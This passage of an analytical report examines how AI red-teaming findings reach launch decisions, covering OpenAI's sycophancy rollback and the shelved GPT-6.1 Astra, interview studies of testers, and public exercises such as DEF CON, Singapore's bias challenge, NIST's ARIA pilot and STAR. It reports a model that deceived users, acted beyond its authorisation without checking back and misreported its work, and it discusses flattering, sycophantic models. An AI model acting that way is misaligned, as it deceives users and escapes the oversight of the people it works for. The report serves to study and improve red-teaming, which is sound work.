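OpenAI presented the decision as a choice between launching and withholding, but it could also have taken a few days to measure the behavior behind the unease. Testers could have written several hundred messages in which a user announces a reckless plan or a false belief, then compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. That would have given OpenAI a number to weigh against the A/B test. Google's ProFair testers did something similar when they tried to reproduce a colleague's worrying result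 in different ways.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, explain even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release.

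The commitment on testers' judgements is the most important of these, and it went against the trend, since Meta was replacing much of its human launch review with automated decisions. It is also the hardest to verify, because OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers would stop a launch or who would decide. The sycophancy tests are easier to hold the company to, but they address the last failure, and the next one may involve a behaviour nobody has thought to measure. Volunteers could help find such behaviours if they describe their experience in their own words. If OpenAI only counts their ratings, they may reward flattery, as the users in the A/B test did.

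### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

OpenAI had planned to put a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

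Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to the user (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI also found what it considered high levels of deception, and the model went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions.

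When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o rollback, it said that it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. By 2026, it had blocked a launch partly because of deception, which is consistent with its 2025 promise.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that a finding of social harm would now have the same effect. The concerns about Astra were deception and unauthorised action, which no customer wants from software that operates their computer, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a safety one. It is harder for a company to hold a model back for sycophancy, because users liked it, at least at first. OpenAI also hasn't published the scores or the threshold behind the Astra decision, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

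Public cases are also a biased sample. Millions of people can notice a bad launch, but the public rarely hears about a release that a company stops or delays because of testing. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came from a newspaper report that OpenAI then confirmed. Companies may act on their testers' findings more often than the known failures suggest.

### How organisations receive findings

To learn about testing inside companies, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. They came from technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects, and their products ranged from a virtual fitting room to a therapy chatbot.

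The main obstacle they described was timing. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described red-teaming that came just before release. At that stage, a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch. Ren and colleagues call the reaction to such findings "organisational resistance".

One participant had tested weather prediction software. His team generated false reports of disasters, which the leadership at first thought might attract attention on social media. The testers then found they could reach the underlying system and pause the sensors, a flaw the defending engineers could not fix. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another participant said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted at letting the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

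These testers had much firmer evidence than OpenAI's did, because nobody could dismiss a paused sensor as a matter of taste. Their finding still met resistance because of the cost of fixing the problem. Testers may therefore need to turn a hunch into a measurement to change a launch decision, but that won't always be enough.

In other organisations the red team found little in the first place, which Ren and colleagues attribute to "organisational inertia". One participant said testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults along the same lines. Another said a manager told the team to use its imagination and skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. This is risky because nobody then checks whether the fix worked.

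Some teams tested only for what a regulator might punish. A domain expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, so as not to attract regulators. Ren and colleagues call this "organisational mediocracy". A fixed list of known harms has the same weakness as a test that checks only for too little diversity, because testers can complete it without trying a request that the product handles badly.

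Red teams also tended to be small and junior. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Low status makes a warning easier to ignore, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also overruled its hands-on testers, whom it describes as experienced model designers.

Two earlier studies of people who work on AI ethics, both of which Ren and colleagues summarise, are consistent with this account. Ali and colleagues (2023) identified three difficulties: prioritising ethics under pressure to launch, quantifying it at companies run on metrics, and keeping knowledge and relationships intact through reorganisations. The second resembles what happened with GPT-4o, and Twitter's loss of its ethics team is an example of the third. Ali and colleagues also found that raising concerns could put employees at personal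 risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. Rakova and colleagues (2021) argued that responsible-AI policies take effect only when a company's structure and daily work support them.

### What interviews can't establish

Unlike most company reports, the interviews show how a finding can get lost, but they can't show how often. Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people with similar experiences may be overrepresented. Five of the 17 participants were university researchers, who don't face a company's launch deadlines, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Many worked under Chinese content rules, which probably explains some of the reliance on lists of forbidden terms. Several of the most striking stories, including the one about the weather sensors, concern security flaws rather than social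 harms.

The accounts also come almost entirely from testers. A junior tester may see a manager reject a finding without knowing that another team had already fixed the problem, or that the manager had weighed it against something more serious. Ren and colleagues did not check the accounts against internal records, and interviewees who have signed confidentiality agreements may leave out the details others would need to check them.

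A company could use its own files to work out how often testers' warnings change launch decisions. For each launch, it would record the red team's serious findings, whether it fixed them, delayed the release or went ahead anyway, and what harm appeared afterwards. OpenAI published roughly this information for a single update, after the launch had failed. To answer the same question, outsiders would also need this record for the launches that went well and for those that never took place.

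## Public red-teaming events: who tests and what they find

Company red teams usually keep their findings private, but since 2023 several organisations have invited outsiders to test AI models and published at least some of the results. Humane Intelligence, led by Twitter's former ethics director Rumman Chowdhury, helped run the best-known of these exercises. The results depend heavily on who takes part, what the organisers ask them to look for and who judges the answers.

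### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots misbehave. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes a "jeopardy-style" contest, in which participants choose challenges from a board and score points for completing them. The challenges covered false information, privacy and harm to society.

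Participants spent little effort on bias. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) sorted a sample of 3,883 DEF CON conversations by subject. About 25 percent concerned passwords, personal details or financial data, and 9 percent concerned mathematics. Only 7 percent concerned racism, race and gender bias, or hatred of a demographic group.

Bias is harder to score than a factual error. A judge can check a chatbot's multiplication with a calculator. But if the chatbot writes a story in which the nurse is a woman and the surgeon is a man, the judge has to decide whether one story is evidence of a stereotype, whether the stereotype is harmful and whether the tester's request invited it. Testers competing for points therefore have a reason to look for factual errors rather than bias.

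The organisers changed the format the next year. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls the second event less flashy and more procedural, with less interest in one-off prompts. *To Err is AI* (2024) explains that one aim was to learn from how security researchers report flaws.

### Singapore's test of cultural bias

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise devoted to bias in November and December 2024. The testers were 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They tested four models, made by Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, in English and in their own languages. They had to behave like ordinary users and not use tricks to break the models' safeguards, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

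One tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, and the tester flagged this as racial stereotyping. But a model that randomly assigned one name from each group would produce the same arrangement one time in six, so the tester would need to repeat the request to show a pattern.

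Testers flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The table shows the share accepted for each type of bias.

| Type of bias | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social and economic status | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
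| All types | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA concludes that safeguards may be weaker in regional languages, although it treats its results as indicative only. The difference could also come from who scored the responses, since staff affiliated with IMDA scored those in English, while an annotator appointed for each country scored those in that country's language. To separate the two explanations, IMDA could have had the same bilingual annotators score responses to matching prompts in both languages.

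The scoring rules affected another headline result, that testers needed only one prompt for 86 percent of the accepted responses. IMDA cites this as evidence that bias is easy to elicit, but testers had good reason to use few prompts, because a success with one prompt earned three points and a success with three earned only one.

IMDA acknowledged that some answers were hard to judge. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged the answer for lacking regional inclusivity, but IMDA thought that penalising it might be unwarranted, since many people look for a partner from a similar culture. Other testers forced the model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have chosen the group named first, which testers could have checked by reversing the order.

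An online round with 308 participants produced another 1,887 accepted responses. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later exercise with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. That exercise focused on data leakage instead of bias, which brought it closer to security testing.

### The US government's pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for its pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, with red-teamers, and in what it calls field testing, where people used them for ordinary tasks.

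The tasks were harmless stand-ins for social harms. Red-teamers tried to make a chatbot reveal the ending of a television series, which represented leaking private or dangerous information. They also tried to make it give false travel directions or suggest a meal that broke a user's dietary rules. The meal task represented problems of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Using stand-ins makes failures easier to recognise, but a chatbot that respects a user's nut allergy may still stereotype that user.

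Even these failures were not always clear. NIST (2025) published 964 risk annotations that four people made on conversations from the pilot. The annotators found a violation in 185 cases, found none in 445, and could not tell in 111. They made no decision in the other 223 because of their answer to an earlier question.

NIST also published example risk scores for three unnamed applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst. Application C, a meal planner, scored 6.30 with scripted prompts, 3.39 with red-teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users. Application B, tested on television spoilers, scored 2.29 with scripted prompts, 3.55 with red-teamers and 4.29 with ordinary users. B scored worse with users than with red-teamers largely because of the users' own questionnaires; annotators rated the two groups' conversations almost equally. A company that relied on one kind of test could have reached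 a different view of either product.

NIST published its instructions, questionnaires and annotation counts, but the public learned much less about a follow-up event. According to a participant's blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, the organisers invited the 30 best of more than 500 online testers to a conference in Virginia in 2024, where they attacked four systems. The participant later wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the testers' report on the flaws they found never came out. The participant hints that the change of US administration in January 2025 was the reason, but gives no evidence beyond the timing. Engineers from some developers attended, so companies may have used the findings anyway.

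NIST has continued with the approach and issued a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026.

### Choosing the testers and the judges

The STAR procedure, which Weidinger and colleagues developed at Google, addresses three weaknesses of open contests: uneven coverage, judges who don't belong to the group concerned, and averaging that hides disagreements.

To even out coverage, STAR uses software to write each tester's instructions by combining randomly chosen values. One tester might be told to use the model for entertainment, target Black women and, with a medium level of hostility, make the model break a rule on stereotypes. The tester chooses the topic. In January 2024, 225 STAR testers held 8,360 conversations with an unreleased or otherwise proprietary model. About 51 percent of STAR's sampled conversations concerned race, gender or demographic hatred, compared with 7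 percent of DEF CON's.

Weidinger and colleagues infer that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because some of the clustering at DEF CON may reflect the contest's own menu of challenges. But STAR clearly gave its organisers more control, and the even spread let them compare combinations of race and gender. They found that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a difference they could have missed by testing race and gender separately.

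STAR next matches judges to the group under attack, so Hispanic women, for example, judge conversations about Hispanic women. Matched judges found a violation in 45 percent of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. For other judges, the paper gives 30 percent in one place and 39 percent in another. The higher figure fits better with its separate results for the two rules, both 41 percent. The difference between matched and other judges was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Matched judges more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may take as compliments.

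Matching the attackers made no significant difference to their success. A company with few testers from a particular group might therefore do better to have those testers judge conversations than produce them.

STAR has two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their reasons. If their ratings differ by at least two points, a third person reads the conversation and both explanations, then gives a separate rating. STAR keeps all three ratings. The third raters often identified the question behind the disagreement, such as whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it. Agreement was still only moderate, at about 0.5 on a measure where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions, which a company could fix before its next test.

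### How the wording steers the search

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the instructions matter. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. They then rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, while the narrowest was about making the poison ricin.

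An AI model used each of the 45 resulting versions of the instructions to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five models, including the one that had written them. A separate AI model judged the 20,812 usable responses. The attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. The success rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 percent when they did not. It was 14.9 percent for medium-length instructions, 18.0 percent for short ones and 19.2 percent for long ones.

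Describing the harm in more detail had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded. It lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6 to 12.5 percent, but for psychological harm both the broadest and the narrowest versions had higher success rates than the middle one. The kind of harm named mattered almost as much as the model under attack. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, enough to raise a rate of 18 percent to about 21 percent, while a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31.

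The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about the kind of harm. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, so another difference between the texts could explain the result. The attackers were also software, not people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may cause a model to refuse, and human testers may not respond to definitions in the same way. Their advice to publish the instructions with the results is still sound, because readers can't interpret a low number of harms without knowing what the testers were looking for.

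### Discovery or display

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that exercises called red-teaming differed in their purpose, the system tested, the people and methods involved, and the decisions that followed. If a company doesn't have to define the scope or report the results, it can announce that it red-teamed a product without revealing whether it tested for a particular harm. Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", and they propose a list of questions for organisers to answer about each exercise.

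Defenders of open exercises reply that a test's scope cannot include harms nobody has identified yet. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), by organisers of the ARIA and Singapore exercises, argues for public red-teaming. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a NIST official similarly credited human testers with revealing effects "not known ahead of time".

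Singapore's experience partly supports them. In workshops before the contest, Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, and Vietnamese participants described a bias against young people, whereas Western tests usually look for bias against old people. IMDA added a category for such problems, and 127 of the 1,335 accepted responses fell into it. Participants in Twitter's bias bounty had also found harms that the company's own researchers had not measured.

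Those discoveries came from inviting people with different knowledge, and organisers can do that while still defining the scope and reporting in full. They could assign most sessions by a scheme like STAR's, leave the rest unassigned, and ask every tester, as NIST's questionnaire did, whether anything harmful happened outside the assigned task.

Both kinds of exercise can still miss what troubles ordinary users. Weidinger and colleagues also sorted conversations that real users had flagged as undesirable. About 30 percent were requests for advice or recommendations, compared with about 1 percent of STAR's conversations and less than 1 percent of DEF CON's. Some users may have flagged answers that were unhelpful rather than harmful, but a company could still read a sample of flagged conversations before deciding what its red team should test.

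### Why a count of successes is not a rate of harm

Singapore's overall acceptance rate of 60 percent is the share of flagged responses that annotators accepted, not the share of prompts that produced a biased response. Testers flagged only the responses they thought were biased. If a tester sends 100 prompts, flags 10 responses and has 6 accepted, the acceptance rate is 60 percent, but only 6 percent of the prompts produced an accepted case.

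Even the 6 percent would not apply to users, who ask for different things. To estimate the harm among them, a company has to multiply how often people make each kind of request by how often the model fails on it:

harmful answers = number of requests × failure rate, added up over all kinds of request

A chatbot might receive 1,000 requests a day for ethnic jokes and 200,000 for career advice, and give harmful answers to half of the joke requests and 1 percent of the advice requests. A red team would find the joke failures almost immediately and might never notice the advice failures, even though there are 2,000 harmful advice answers a day and only 500 harmful jokes. These counts also leave out severity. One piece of bad advice may lead someone to lose a job while a joke does little damage, or the joke may do more harm.

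NIST's plans reflect this distinction. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) treats red-team results as a proxy for adversarial use, and NIST's *AI Evaluations* relies on field testing to find out how often harms occur and whom they affect. The pilot's field testers still worked on assigned tasks, so the first number in the formula could come only from records of real use.

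Success counts remain popular. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming data sets and found that their ideas of risk tended to overlook who uses the model and in what setting. Counts help teams choose what to fix or compare two versions of a model on the same prompts, but launch reviewers who treat them as a forecast may put their effort into the wrong problem.

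### The strain on testers

Testers who look for social harms have to read abusive material and often provoke it themselves. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* cites evidence that repeated exposure to such material has caused psychological harm to content moderators and crowd workers. It warns that red-teamers face similar risks, and that their protection may depend on whether they are employees, contractors or volunteers. Confidentiality agreements make their working conditions hard to study.

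STAR's organisers let participants rest or decline tasks and paid them at least a local living wage for their time, so they had no reason to rush. Matching judges to the group under attack places a particular burden on members of that group, who must read abuse aimed at them. Automation reduces the number of people who must write attacks, but somebody still has to check the results. Software did all the attacking in the framing study, but Feffer and colleagues still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.
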